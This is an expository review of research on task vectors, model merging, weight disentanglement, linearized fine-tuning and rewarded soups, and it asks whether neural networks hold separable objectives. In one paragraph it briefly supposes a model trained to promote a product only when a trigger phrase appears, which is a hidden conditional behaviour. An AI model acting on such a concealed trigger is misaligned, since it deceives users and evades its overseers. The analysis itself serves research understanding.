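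Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, work out how the relation between two tasks affects both operations in a transformer simple enough to analyse. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The one in the paper has a single layer, made up of one attention head and a small feed-forward network. The attention head decides how much weight to give each part of the input. The model starts from random weights rather than pre-trained ones.

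Each task in this setting is a yes-or-no classification with its own pattern vector μ. An input is a sequence of tokens, some equal to μ, some equal to −μ and the rest irrelevant. The answer is yes if μ appears more often than −μ. The correlation between two tasks is ρ = μ₁ · μ₂, which ranges from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues add the task vector for task 1 with coefficient 1 and the task vector for task 2 with coefficient λ, and prove which values of λ are sufficient.

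| Relation between the tasks | To do well on both | To fail at task 2 and keep task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (ρ = 0) | λ of about 1 or more | λ of 0 or less |
| Aligned (ρ > 0) | λ of about 1 − ρ or more | λ of 0 or slightly more, and only if ρ isn't close to 1 |
| Contradictory (ρ < 0) | No suitable λ | Negative λ, within limits |

When two tasks are aligned, the second task vector can be added with a smaller coefficient λ, because training on task 1 has already taught the model part of task 2. In every case λ must stay moderate, because the possible error on task 1 grows with the size of λ.

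In the proof, fine-tuning makes the attention head focus on tokens that carry the task's pattern and turns a sizeable fraction of the feed-forward neurons towards μ or −μ. When two tasks' patterns are at right angles, each task's weight change has a negligible effect on the model's output for the other task's inputs. The theorem doesn't require the two tasks to change different neurons. Their effects stay separate because their inputs differ, which is closer to weight disentanglement than to separate components.

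The result on subtraction is limited because it doesn't address removing an ability that a network already has. For unrelated tasks, λ = 0 meets the condition, which means adding task 1's vector and leaving out task 2's. The network then fails at task 2 because it never learned it. For aligned tasks, even adding a little of task 2's vector qualifies as successful forgetting under the theorem.

Li and colleagues tested their predictions on a vision transformer that classified red or green handwritten digits as odd or even. In task 1, colour matched the answer 95% of the time, with red for odd and green for even. In task 2, it matched 50%, 90% or 5% of the time, which made the tasks unrelated, aligned or contradictory, respectively. Addition worked as predicted. The best merged models scored 91.8% and 88.4% on the two unrelated tasks, and 95.6% and 92.5% on the aligned ones, but only 79.5%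 and 62.5% on the contradictory ones.

The results on forgetting have a simpler explanation than the theorem. The last column of the table below shows the score a classifier would get on tasks 1 and 2 if it used only the digit's colour.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for forgetting task 2 | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% | 95% and 50% |
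| Aligned | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% | 95% and 90% |
| Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% | 95% and 5% |

The match is within a percentage point throughout, which suggests that the edited models were mostly using colour. If so, the task 2 scores measure how well the colour rule fits each dataset and are weak evidence of how much the subtraction removed.

An experiment with Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, comes closer to real forgetting. The researchers trained the model on two Harry Potter novels and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. They measured how closely the model's text overlapped with each original. The overlap fell by 37% for the target book, 35% for the other Harry Potter book and 15% for *Pride and Prejudice*. The product of gradients would lead us to expect this spillover when tasks overlap. Subtracting one disposition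 may likewise affect closely related ones.

Li and colleagues also prove a result about new tasks whose pattern is partly a mixture of patterns from tasks the network has already learned, though this doesn't prove that task analogies work. If γ_i is the correlation between the new task and known task i, the result requires that Σλ_iγ_i and Σλ_iγ_i² both exceed a threshold slightly above 1, and that no coefficient λ_i is too large. In a test with coloured digits, the best of several hundred pairs of coefficients was 1.2 and −0.6. The resulting model scored 91.7% on the new task, compared with 88.1% for the better of the two source models and 92.2% for a model trained directly on the task.

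However, that pair doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. With the measured correlations of 0.792 and −0.637, the two sums are about 1.33 and 0.51. The researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.2 for this test, reasoning that a real classifier may need a smaller margin than the theory assumes. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the success neither contradicts the theorem nor strictly confirms it.

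### Very wide networks and combined outputs

Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, study transformers with very wide layers. In these networks, fine-tuning changes each weight so little that the outputs are almost linear in the weights, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. Real models can behave differently. Fine-tuned CLIP models, for example, are not linear in their weights.

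The theorem on addition relies on a comparison between inputs known as the neural tangent kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The kernel is zero when the outputs on x and x′ are sensitive to the weights in unrelated ways, so that training on one input leaves the output on the other unchanged. Sun and Raskutti derive weight disentanglement by assuming that the functions the kernel generates from the two tasks' data are orthogonal. Near-linearity is enough to make the two tasks' effects add, but the derivation relies on orthogonality to confine each effect to its own task's inputs.

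They justify the assumption by pointing out that task vectors are nearly orthogonal in practice. In the linear regime, a kernel of zero between tasks does make their vectors orthogonal, but vectors can also be orthogonal because positive and negative kernel values cancel out, so orthogonality doesn't show that the kernel is zero. In experiments with GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, they found that addition also worked for pairs of tasks with correlated vectors.

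Their theorem on negation covers less than its name suggests. They define the negated model as the fine-tuned weights minus the task vector, which restores the pre-trained model. They then prove that the pre-trained model has a larger expected error on the task than the fine-tuned one. The theorem doesn't cover subtracting the task vector from the pre-trained weights, which is what Ilharco and colleagues tested.

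Skills can also add up without any merging of weights. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition*, run a base model and several specialists side by side and combine their predictions for the next token:

log p = log p_base + Σ (log p_i − log p_base) + constant

This has the same form as task arithmetic, with log-probabilities in place of weights. It provably combines skills correctly if, at each point in the text, at most one specialist's predictions differ from the base model's. For example, if one specialist changes every A to B and another changes every C to D, the combination makes both changes.

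For models that are linear maps, adding weight changes gives the same result as adding output changes, whether or not the specialists affect different outputs. Kumar and colleagues need separate outputs only to guarantee that the combined model agrees with each specialist in that specialist's own area. Even in this simplest case, then, weight changes can add up and still interfere with each other.

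They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with one specialist in mathematics and one in coding.

| Benchmark | Base model | Coding specialist | Mathematics specialist | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.3 | 16.7 | 25.5 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 3.7 | 24.4 | 13.4 | 30.5 |
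| MBPP+ (coding) | 33.9 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 39.4 |

The combination beat the coding specialist at coding and kept most of the mathematical skill. The three networks stayed intact, so the result can't be evidence that a single network stores mathematics and coding in separate parts. Interference also appeared without any shared weight changes. The GSM8K score fell by nine points, and when the researchers combined more than two specialists, quality dropped sharply because the models became inconsistent about when to stop writing.

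The proof is of little use for understanding competing objectives. It requires that only one specialist act at a time, but preferences for brief and for thorough answers, for instance, would influence the same word choices. Kumar and colleagues say the separation might exist in a more abstract space of features, as with two writing styles, but they don't explain why pre-training would produce it.

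### What would count as evidence of separate parts

Even random weight changes add up if they are small enough, so additivity alone can't establish that a network has separable components. Better evidence would have to include a result that small changes to shared weights don't explain.

Researchers could test for a separate part by using one fine-tuning run to pick out a small set of weights that seems to carry an objective, then checking the same set in models from separate runs. If the set is a separate part, changing only those weights should redirect the model's behaviour and leave its skills intact, while equally large changes to other weights should not have this effect. The test needs several runs because Park and Cho found that two runs on the same task can produce quite different weight changes with nearly the same effect. A set that matters in only one run may just be a product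 of how that run happened to go.

Transplanting an objective would be even stronger evidence. Suppose two agents learn the same skills in pursuit of different goals, and the difference between their weights is added to the weights of a third agent that has a skill they lack. If that difference carries a separable objective, the third agent should use its own skill to pursue the new goal, including in situations where the two goals call for different actions. Habits copied from the first two agents wouldn't be enough to produce this behavior, because neither agent learned that skill. The experiment would need two controls, one adding a random vector of the same size and the other adding the weight change from one agent alone. The second control is needed because the earlier image analogies worked just as well without the subtraction.

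Longer fine-tuning runs would make either test more demanding. The gap between merging and joint training grows as the weights move further from their starting values, so if an objective still transferred cleanly after a long run, small steps adding up would be a less likely explanation. A failure would tell us less than a success, because a large enough change can damage any network, whether or not it has separate parts.

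## Tests of whether fine-tuning is linear

The effects of small weight changes add up in any smooth network, but that explains task arithmetic only if fine-tuning keeps the changes small enough. Earlier work had suggested that it does and that a fine-tuned network therefore responds almost linearly to its task vector. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested this on CLIP, using the eight image tasks from the original experiments.

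### Replacing the network with its linear approximation

The test takes the first-order expansion behind the local-linearity reading and treats it as a model in its own right:

f_lin(x; θ_pre + τ) = f(x; θ_pre) + τ · ∇f(x; θ_pre)

The researchers fine-tuned CLIP in the ordinary way, then applied the resulting task vector to f_lin instead of the real network. They call this post-hoc linearization because they linearize the network only after training. If fine-tuning stays within the range where the expansion is accurate, f_lin should perform about as well as the real network.

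On single tasks, the linear copy performed much worse than the real network at all three model sizes. The fine-tuned models therefore depend on non-linear effects, but task arithmetic could still have a linear explanation if only the linear part of each vector's effect matters once vectors are combined. To test this, the researchers added the eight vectors together in both the real network and the linear copy, and also subtracted each vector on its own. They tuned the scaling coefficient separately for the two models. In a third version, they trained the linear copy itself, so that the task vectors suited the linear model from the start. The table gives the results for ViT-B/32.

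| Version | Accuracy after adding eight vectors | Normalized accuracy | Target accuracy after subtraction | ImageNet accuracy after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 48.4% | – | 48.4% | 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, real network | 71.4% | 76.5% | 24.0% | 60.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearized afterwards | 57.1% | 81.9% | 14.8% | 60.3% |
| Linearized during training | 76.5% | 85.4% | 10.9% | 60.8% |

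Normalized accuracy is the merged model's accuracy on each task divided by the specialist's accuracy on that task, averaged across tasks. Each version has its own specialists, so a linearized merged model is compared only with linearized specialists.

The drop in accuracy from 71.4% to 57.1% is evidence against the simple linear account. Both models use the same task vectors, so if linear effects explained why addition works, removing the nonlinear effects should have made little difference. Adding the vectors raised the real network's accuracy by 23 points, but the linear copy reproduced fewer than 9 of them. For the largest model, ViT-L/14, the linear copy reproduced about half of the gain.

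The linear copy nevertheless lost a smaller share of its accuracy to merging. Its specialists were weaker before merging, at roughly 70% accuracy (57.1 divided by 0.819), compared with about 90% for the real ones. The non-linear effects make each specialist better but also make the task vectors interfere more. Training f_lin directly recovers most of the specialists' accuracy while keeping interference low, which is why the third version did best at both addition and subtraction.

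The advantage of linearized training over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 5.1 points in ViT-B/32 to 3.4 in ViT-L/14. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight in a larger model has to move less to fit the same data, which keeps the model closer to its linear approximation. In language models, though, size alone doesn't determine how well linearized training works. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning* (Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi, 2025) reports that it lowered the accuracy of a merged T5-Large from 75.4% to 69.4%.

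More recent work on language models shows how to make fine-tuning nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights:

training objective = task loss + (β/2) ‖θ − θ_pre‖²

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that the penalty keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, their upper limit on this distance grows in proportion to training time. They also derive a limit on how much the network's outputs can differ from those of the linearized model, although this limit still grows with time. Too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the task. The paper's title is stronger than its result, since they acknowledge that fine-tuning without the penalty isn't always linear.

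### Weight disentanglement

If linearity isn't what makes addition work, something else has to limit the interference. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues give that role to weight disentanglement, which confines each vector's effect to its own task's inputs. Suppose there are T tasks, and no input belongs to more than one of them. The network is disentangled with respect to their task vectors if

f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre + λ_tτ_t) for every input x of task t

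f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ_Tτ_T) = f(x; θ_pre) for every input x outside all the tasks

For example, when given a picture of a digit, the merged model must produce the same output as a model with only the digit vector added. The property doesn't require accuracy, so a merged model that reproduced the outputs of eight inaccurate specialist models would satisfy it.

To measure departures from this ideal for a pair of tasks, the researchers define a disentanglement error:

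ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = (share of task 1's inputs where adding λ₂τ₂ changes the prediction) + (share of task 2's inputs where adding λ₁τ₁ changes the prediction)

The error runs from 0 to 2. They computed it for coefficients between −3 and 3, using 2,048 test images from each dataset. In CLIP, the error grew once both coefficients exceeded 1, which is the early scaling result mentioned above. The linearized models had low error over a wider range of coefficients.

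Some of the low error near the starting point would occur in any network, because neither vector changes many predictions when both coefficients are close to zero. Low error is informative only where the coefficients are large enough for the model to have learned the tasks. CLIP partly passes this stricter test, since its merged models perform well at coefficients below 1.

Disentanglement requires more than linearity. In a linearized model, the effects of two task vectors add exactly, but adding τ_B leaves the model's outputs on task A's inputs unchanged only if τ_B · ∇f(x) is zero for those inputs. Iurada and colleagues stress that linearizing a network does not by itself make this product zero.

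Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to offer a partial explanation, for linearized models, of why that product would be small in practice. Training such a model amounts to mixing a fixed set of patterns, called the kernel's eigenfunctions, each of which assigns a number to every possible input. If a task uses only patterns that are zero on every other task's inputs, adding its vector can't change the model's outputs on those inputs.

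The researchers looked for such localized patterns in CLIP. They measured the patterns that the model uses to classify satellite images on 200 satellite images and 200 photographs of cars, and found them much stronger on the satellite images. The patterns are localized in the sense of being confined to certain inputs, and they could still involve every weight in the network. CLIP may simply represent satellite images and cars so differently that training on one barely affects its response to the other.

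Localized patterns are enough for disentanglement but aren't always necessary, because patterns that extend to other inputs can cancel each other out there. Sometimes neither localization nor cancellation is possible, for example when the data are spread evenly around a circle and the network is untrained and fully connected. The network's patterns are then waves that run all the way round the circle. No combination of finitely many waves can be zero along one stretch without being zero everywhere, so tasks on different stretches necessarily interfere.

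### Networks without pre-training

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with randomly initialized vision transformers to test whether disentanglement is a general property of neural networks. All eight copies of a given model started from the same random weights. The table shows average accuracy on the eight tasks.

| Model and training | Before training | Each specialist on its own task | After adding eight vectors |
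|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, ordinary | 5.3% | 48.5% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/32, linearized | 5.3% | 27.8% | 3.8% |
| ViT-L/14, ordinary | 5.2% | 18.0% | 4.8% |
| ViT-L/14, linearized | 5.2% | 24.8% | 6.1% |

The models fine-tuned on single tasks learned something about those tasks, but adding their task vectors together removed almost all of it. Disentanglement error was also high for every pair of tasks that the researchers plotted. They conclude that networks acquire disentanglement during pre-training.

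The length of the fine-tuning step cannot fully explain the failure of ordinary training. In the linearized networks, the effects of task vectors add exactly however far the weights move, yet adding the vectors still left accuracy near chance. Pre-training must therefore both shorten the step and make each task's vector fairly harmless on other tasks' inputs.

The type of pre-training seems to matter too. A ViT-B/16 pre-trained to recognize ImageNet categories reached a normalized accuracy of 52.2% after addition, compared with 80.0% for the CLIP model of the same architecture. However, the ImageNet model also needed new classification layers, which started from random weights, so the comparison isn't clean. How pre-training produces disentanglement is still unclear, and Favero, who worked on the original experiments, lists it as an open question in his 2025 thesis, *The Physics of Data and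 Tasks*.

### Where training moves the weights and how the outputs respond

These results don't conflict with the theorem that adding task vectors approximates joint training, because the theorem is about where training moves the weights, while post-hoc linearization tests how the outputs depend on the weights.

Suppose a network's output is the square of its single weight, which starts at 1. The first training step for task A raises the weight by 0.1, and the first step for task B raises it by 0.3. Adding the two changes gives a weight of 1.4, the same as one step of joint training on the summed losses. The match is exact even though the linear approximation at the starting weight is inaccurate, predicting an output of 1.8 when the actual output is 1.96.

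The sum of task vectors can also differ from the result of joint training when the network is perfectly linear. In the earlier example with two quadratic losses, we can take the network's output to be the weight itself, which makes the network linear. The sum of the two task vectors still overshot joint training from the second step on.

CLIP can therefore fail the linearization test while its merged weights stay close to those of joint training. The theorem doesn't guarantee this closeness, because each CLIP model went through 2,000 updates with a variant of Adam, an optimizer the theorem doesn't cover. Rejecting the strict linear account also doesn't show that CLIP has separate parts, because a non-linear network can still use the same weights for every task.

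### Why objectives don't fit the definition

Weight disentanglement applies only to tasks whose inputs don't overlap. The inputs for different objectives usually do overlap, because an objective matters wherever the system can act on it. For instance, a preference for brief answers and a preference for thorough ones are relevant to nearly all the same prompts.

Dropping the condition doesn't help. If the same prompt x belonged to both tasks, the definition would require

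f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ_pre + λ₁τ₁) = f(x; θ_pre + λ₂τ₂)

Setting λ₂ to zero turns the last expression into f(x; θ_pre), the output of the original model, so adding τ₁ would have to leave the output unchanged. Setting λ₁ to zero shows the same for τ₂. Two vectors can therefore satisfy the definition on shared inputs only if neither changes the model's output on those inputs.

The error measure has a similar problem. A model that balances brevity against thoroughness should often answer differently from a model with only one of these preferences. The measure would count each difference as an error, even if the developers wanted that balance.

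A network can thus be perfectly disentangled without having any goals. A lookup table with one section for each dataset would pass the test. A system with a separable goal can also fail it. For example, replacing the reward model in the planning agent PlaNet could change its choices in almost any situation, so two such changes would overlap nearly everywhere. Low disentanglement error is therefore good evidence that a network's skills on particular kinds of input can be edited independently, but it is little evidence that its goals can be.

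Some goals do fit the definition. A developer might train one model to promote a product only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and another to refuse requests only when a different phrase appears. If no prompt contains both phrases, the two behaviours have separate inputs. But this special case avoids the difficulty of combining goals that compete over the same decision.

The literature sometimes blurs the distinction between separate tasks and conflicting objectives. *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (Jin, Hou and colleagues, 2024) justifies pursuing disentanglement by pointing to tasks with potentially conflicting objectives. But its main benchmark consists of the same eight image tasks, each with its own dataset, so the merged model never has to resolve such a conflict. Testing that would require merging models trained on different rewards for the same inputs.

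### Blending weights and blending features

Another line of work looks inside the network, at the features computed by each layer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, compared two ways of blending a pair of specialists fine-tuned from the same model. One way is to blend their weights and run the resulting network. The other is to run both specialists and blend their features. Cross-task linearity means that the results nearly match at every layer l:

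f⁽ˡ⁾(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) ≈ αf⁽ˡ⁾(θ_A) + (1 − α)f⁽ˡ⁾(θ_B)

Here α, between 0 and 1, is specialist A's share of the blend. Linear mode connectivity, by contrast, concerns how well the blended model performs, and it doesn't generally hold for specialists in different tasks.

The researchers tested small image networks trained on rotated digits or on different groups of CIFAR-100 categories, along with published vision transformers and T5 models. For each input, they compared the direction and length of the two sets of features. The directions had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the lengths also agreed closely. The two specialists' features were less similar to each other, except where they already nearly coincided, so similarity between the specialists doesn't fully explain the match in direction. *SyMerge* (2024) separately reports pairing the ViT-B/32 scene-recognition model with each of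 the other seven specialists and finding that the directions stayed close for every blend from 10% to 90%.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues conjecture that pre-trained networks act roughly as linear maps from weights to features. This can hold even though post-hoc linearization fails, because the two tests tolerate different amounts of curvature. Blending stays between two trained models, while the first-order expansion extrapolates from the slope at the starting point. Suppose again that the output is the square of a single weight, and that training moves the weight from 1 to 2. Halfway along, the real output is 2.25 and the average of the two endpoints is 2.5, a gap of 0.25. The slope at the start predicts an output of 3 at the end, where the real output is 4, a gap of 1. For any quadratic curve, the second gap is four times the first. A moderately curved network can therefore do well on the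 blending test and badly on the linearization test.

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) argues that the path from the pre-trained weights to a specialist is even straighter than the path between two specialists, provided the specialist is closer to the pre-trained weights than to the other specialist. In its experiments on six tasks, accuracy rose smoothly along the path from the pre-trained weights. This supports the claim only indirectly, since accuracy can rise smoothly while the features follow a curve.

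Cross-task linearity is more directly relevant to objectives than disentanglement is, because it can hold for two models on the same input. If it held for two agents with different goals, the merged agent would score each possible action with a weighted average of the two agents' scores. This would be closer to averaging the two routes in the rat example than to planning one path that collects all three pieces of cheese. The evidence so far comes from classifiers and text models, so extending it to agents is speculative.

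### Training task vectors to interfere less

Since 2024, several groups have tried to improve disentanglement by changing how fine-tuning works. Each method aims at a different condition.

Jin and colleagues train only the attention modules of a vision transformer, which control how information moves between parts of an image. They want a model that behaves almost linearly without the drawbacks of linearizing it. On the post-hoc test, these models were closer to their linear copies than models whose whole network was trained.

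Iurada and colleagues require that a task's vector have no first-order effect on other tasks' inputs. Checking this directly would take data from those tasks. They avoid needing that data by training only the 1% to 10% of weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive. Which weights these are varies little from task to task. When they used data from one task to find and remove the least sensitive tenth of the weights, accuracy on the other tasks did not fall much.

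Liu and colleagues, whose ideal of separate features rarely holds, add a penalty called OrthoReg:

penalty = sum over layers of ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

Here ΔW is the change in a layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. The penalty pushes the columns of each ΔW towards right angles with one another. Liu and colleagues argue that, under the linear approximation, this also brings the vectors for different tasks closer to right angles and so reduces interference.

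Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, penalize interference itself. For a linearized model, adding task B's vector changes the outputs on task A's inputs by an average squared amount of

λ_B² τ_Bᵀ G_A τ_B

The matrix G_A summarizes how sensitive the outputs on task A's inputs are to each combination of weights. It is far too large to store, so the researchers use a compact approximation. Computing the approximations for all eight image tasks took about four minutes. Training on task B can then protect task A without using any of task A's images.

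The table compares each method with the ordinary fine-tuning baseline reported in the same paper, when all eight task vectors are added to ViT-B/32. Porrello and colleagues combine their penalty with linearized training.

| Method | Condition it aims at | Accuracy: ordinary → new | Normalized accuracy: ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Nearly linear response | 70.0% → 78.4% | 77.0% → 87.4% |
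| Iurada and colleagues | Changes only to weights that matter little for any task | 71.3% → 79.7% | 76.9% → 90.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | Columns of each weight change at right angles | 70.3% → 73.4% | 77.6% → 93.9% |
| Porrello and colleagues | Little change in outputs on other tasks' inputs | 73.5% → 86.0% | 80.4% → 97.8% |

Normalized accuracy can be misleading, because it also rises when the specialists get worse. OrthoReg raised it by 16 points while accuracy rose by only 3. Dividing accuracy by normalized accuracy suggests that the specialists fell from about 91% to about 78%. Had they stayed at 91%, normalized accuracy would have reached only about 81%. Liu and colleagues interpret a score of 100% on ViT-L/14 as almost no interference, but the same calculation implies that the specialists there lost about six points. The specialists produced by the method of Porrello and colleagues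 score about 88% by this calculation, only a few points below ordinary ones.

When ordinary task vectors were added at full strength, with every coefficient fixed at 1, accuracy was 32.0%, well below the original model's 48.4%. Attention-only training gave only 22.5%, so making the model's response more linear was not enough to prevent interference. Linearized training with the penalty gave 85.8%, almost the same as with a tuned coefficient. Each of the resulting vectors also had little first-order effect on inputs from other tasks, as disentanglement requires.

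This success shows that networks can hold eight skills with very little interference, but the researchers had to train them to do so. The training process also used the summaries to identify which other tasks to protect. The success is therefore weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning finds separate components already present in the network.

The results of Iurada and colleagues are evidence against such components. If each task had its own set of weights, training the weights most important to that task should produce vectors that combine well. A method called LoTA does roughly this, but its merged ViT-B/32 scored 64.9%, below ordinary fine-tuning. Training weights that hardly mattered to any task gave 79.7%. In ViT-L/14 the difference shrank to less than a percentage point, so the choice of weights may matter less in larger models.

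*Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) describes mathematically how tasks could share weights in this way. It assumes that the network responds almost linearly and that each internal feature has a direction in weight space that can produce it. Each task vector is then approximately a mixture of a few capability directions, plus a part with no first-order effect on behaviour. If the features overlap enough, the effects of the capability directions also overlap, so changing one capability affects others. The part with no first-order effect could help explain why Park and Cho found such different weight changes in repeated runs on the same task.

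A method that works very well for separate datasets may still be unsuitable for objectives. If two preferences apply to the same prompts, the penalty Porrello and colleagues use pushes the second vector towards leaving the answers to those prompts unchanged, even though the vector is added to change them.

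## Models trained on different rewards and then combined

Researchers can test how competing objectives combine by keeping the prompts the same and changing only the reward. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rewarded soups* by training copies of a model on different rewards and then combining the copies' weights.

### Blending weights instead of rewards

Suppose some users want summaries that are as complete as possible, while others care more about factual accuracy. The standard approach is to train a model on a mixture of two rewards:

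R_mix = (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂

Here μ is the importance of accuracy, and each value of μ needs its own training run. A rewarded soup needs only two runs, however many trade-offs the developers want to offer. They take two copies of the same starting model, train one on R₁ and the other on R₂, and blend the results:

θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

They then choose λ by testing several blends on held-out data. Because the two shares add up to 1, the blend equals the starting weights plus (1 − λ)τ₁ + λτ₂. A rewarded soup is therefore a form of task arithmetic that stays between the two trained models.

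The method relies on two hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity for each reward separately:

R_k(θ_λ) ≥ (1 − λ)R_k(θ₁) + λR_k(θ₂)

The first hypothesis is that a blend scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the two models' scores. The second is that the blends make up the Pareto front, the set of models that can't improve on one reward without losing on another. Nobody knows the true front for a large network, so Rame and colleagues used models trained on a mix of the rewards as their reference.

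For the language experiments, the researchers started from a version of LLaMA-7B, an early model from Meta, that could already follow instructions. One reward model scored a summary's completeness and another scored its accuracy. The blends satisfied the first hypothesis on both news articles and Reddit posts. To compare whole fronts, the researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller number is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for blending and 0.340 for mixed-reward training, which makes blending about 8% worse. On Reddit, blending was about 1% better, with an area of 1.176 compared with 1.186. Blending used a fraction of the training compute in both cases.

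The researchers also trained a simulated humanoid to run. Its reward was its speed minus α times its effort, the sum of its squared actions. After pre-training it with α = 0.1, they trained one copy further with no effort penalty (α = 0) and another with a large one (α = 1). The blends again beat the weighted average of the two specialists' scores on both rewards, but a humanoid trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better than the blends.

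Blending did best relative to mixed-reward training when the rewards were similar. For an image generator with two rewards for beauty, blending gave better trade-offs between them. When the researchers added a third reward for images that a filter classified as safe for work, mixed-reward training did better. That reward conflicted with the other two because the filter flagged poor-quality images less often. In image captioning, the two approaches tied when the rewards were BLEU and ROUGE, which both measure word overlap with human captions. Mixed-reward training did better when one of the rewards was METEOR, and training on METEOR alone had made the other scores worse.

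The captioning experiments also show that the second hypothesis isn't strictly true, since adding a mixed-reward model to the blend improved the front. In some of the other language tests, the objectives barely differed, because all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate.

As a control, the researchers blended two models trained on the same reward with different random seeds. These blends covered only a small part of the front, which supports the claim that the wide range of trade-offs came from the different rewards and not from averaging itself.

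### Why blending doesn't require separate objectives

The first hypothesis holds whenever each reward is a concave (dome-shaped) function of the model's weights, because the hypothesis is the definition of concavity applied to the line between two models.

Suppose a network has two weights, which start at (0, 0). Reward 1 is minus the squared distance from (1, 0), and reward 2 is minus the squared distance from (0, 1). Training on reward 1 takes the weights to (1, 0), where reward 1 is 0 and reward 2 is −2. Training on reward 2 takes them to (0, 1), where reward 1 is −2 and reward 2 is 0. Each reward averages −1 across the two endpoints. Averaging the weights gives (0.5, 0.5), where each reward is −0.5. The combined network therefore beats the endpoint average on both rewards, even though both depend on both weights and neither has its own part of the network.

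Suppose instead that each reward depends on only one weight, so that reward 1 is −(w₁ − 1)² and reward 2 is −(w₂ − 1)². Training produces the same two specialists, and the midpoint again scores higher than the endpoint average (−0.25 versus −0.5). Testing the first hypothesis therefore can't distinguish the two networks, but adding both task vectors at full strength can. The sum is (1, 1), which scores 0, the maximum, on both rewards in the second network. In the first network it scores −1 on both, no better than the untrained weights. The experiments don't include this test because the shares in a rewarded soup add up to 1.

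The best compromise is at the midpoint only if the two domes are equally steep. If reward i has steepness η_i and importance μ_i, Rame and colleagues prove that the best share for its model is

λ_i = μ_iη_i / Σ_j μ_jη_j

If reward 1 in the first network becomes three times as steep and the two rewards stay equally important, the best blend moves to (0.75, 0.25), where the average reward is −0.75, compared with −1 at the midpoint. The two specialists haven't changed, so a share of 75% doesn't mean the blend contains 75% of an objective. In the captioning experiments, setting λ equal to μ came close to the best result.

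Steepness can also vary from weight to weight, and then no single λ suits every weight. Rame and colleagues limit how much this can cost. Suppose each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and the user values both equally. The best blend then has an average reward of 0.75. If M is the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness along any one weight, the most that blending can fall short of the best possible model is

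¼ × ((M − 1)/(M + 1))²

This is 0.03 when M is 2, 0.17 when M is 10, and close to 0.25 when M is very large. The last case includes networks in which each weight matters to only one of the rewards. Such a network could score the maximum of 1 on both rewards by taking each weight from the right specialist, while the blend would score only 0.75. The theory guarantees that blending works well when both rewards depend on the weights in similar ways, which is the opposite of what separate components would imply.

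### A trade-off rather than two goals

Like the merged CLIP models, a rewarded soup behaves much like an average of its specialists' outputs. Rame and colleagues derive this from a first-order expansion whose error grows with the squared distance between the models. Whether the average does well on both rewards depends on how much each model has learned about the outputs it ranks below its top one.

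Suppose a chatbot can give one of three replies. Reply A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, reply B scores the reverse, and reply C scores 0.9 on both. Training one model on the average of the rewards would favour C. Suppose instead that two models are trained separately, one on each reward, and each learns to give the reply that scores highest on its reward 98% of the time and the other two 1% each. Averaging their log-probabilities then produces A or B about 95% of the time and C only about 5%, even though C is the only reply that scores well on both rewards.

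Training for chatbots usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and this penalty changes the result. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy is proportional to

(starting probability) × exp(reward/β)

If the three replies start out equally likely and β = 0.1, the first specialist gives A 73% of the time and C 27%. The second does the same with B and C. Averaging their log-probabilities now gives C 96% of the time, exactly as training on the average reward with the same penalty would. Rame and colleagues used such a penalty for their language models. The penalty offers a simple reason why blending can match mixed-reward training, and that reason involves only probabilities, not parts of a network. The explanation is only approximate for real models, because they produce a reply over many steps and blending combines their weights instead of their probabilities.

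In one example, the models summarized a news article about mobs in Malawi who had killed people they suspected of being vampires. The completeness specialist's summary included the killings, the suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared in response. The accuracy specialist's summary was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." The blended models' summaries mostly became shorter as λ rose, but between λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.8 they also said that the mobs had arrested suspected vampires, which was in neither specialist's summary. A blend can therefore add content that doesn't come from either source model, even when the rewards change smoothly.

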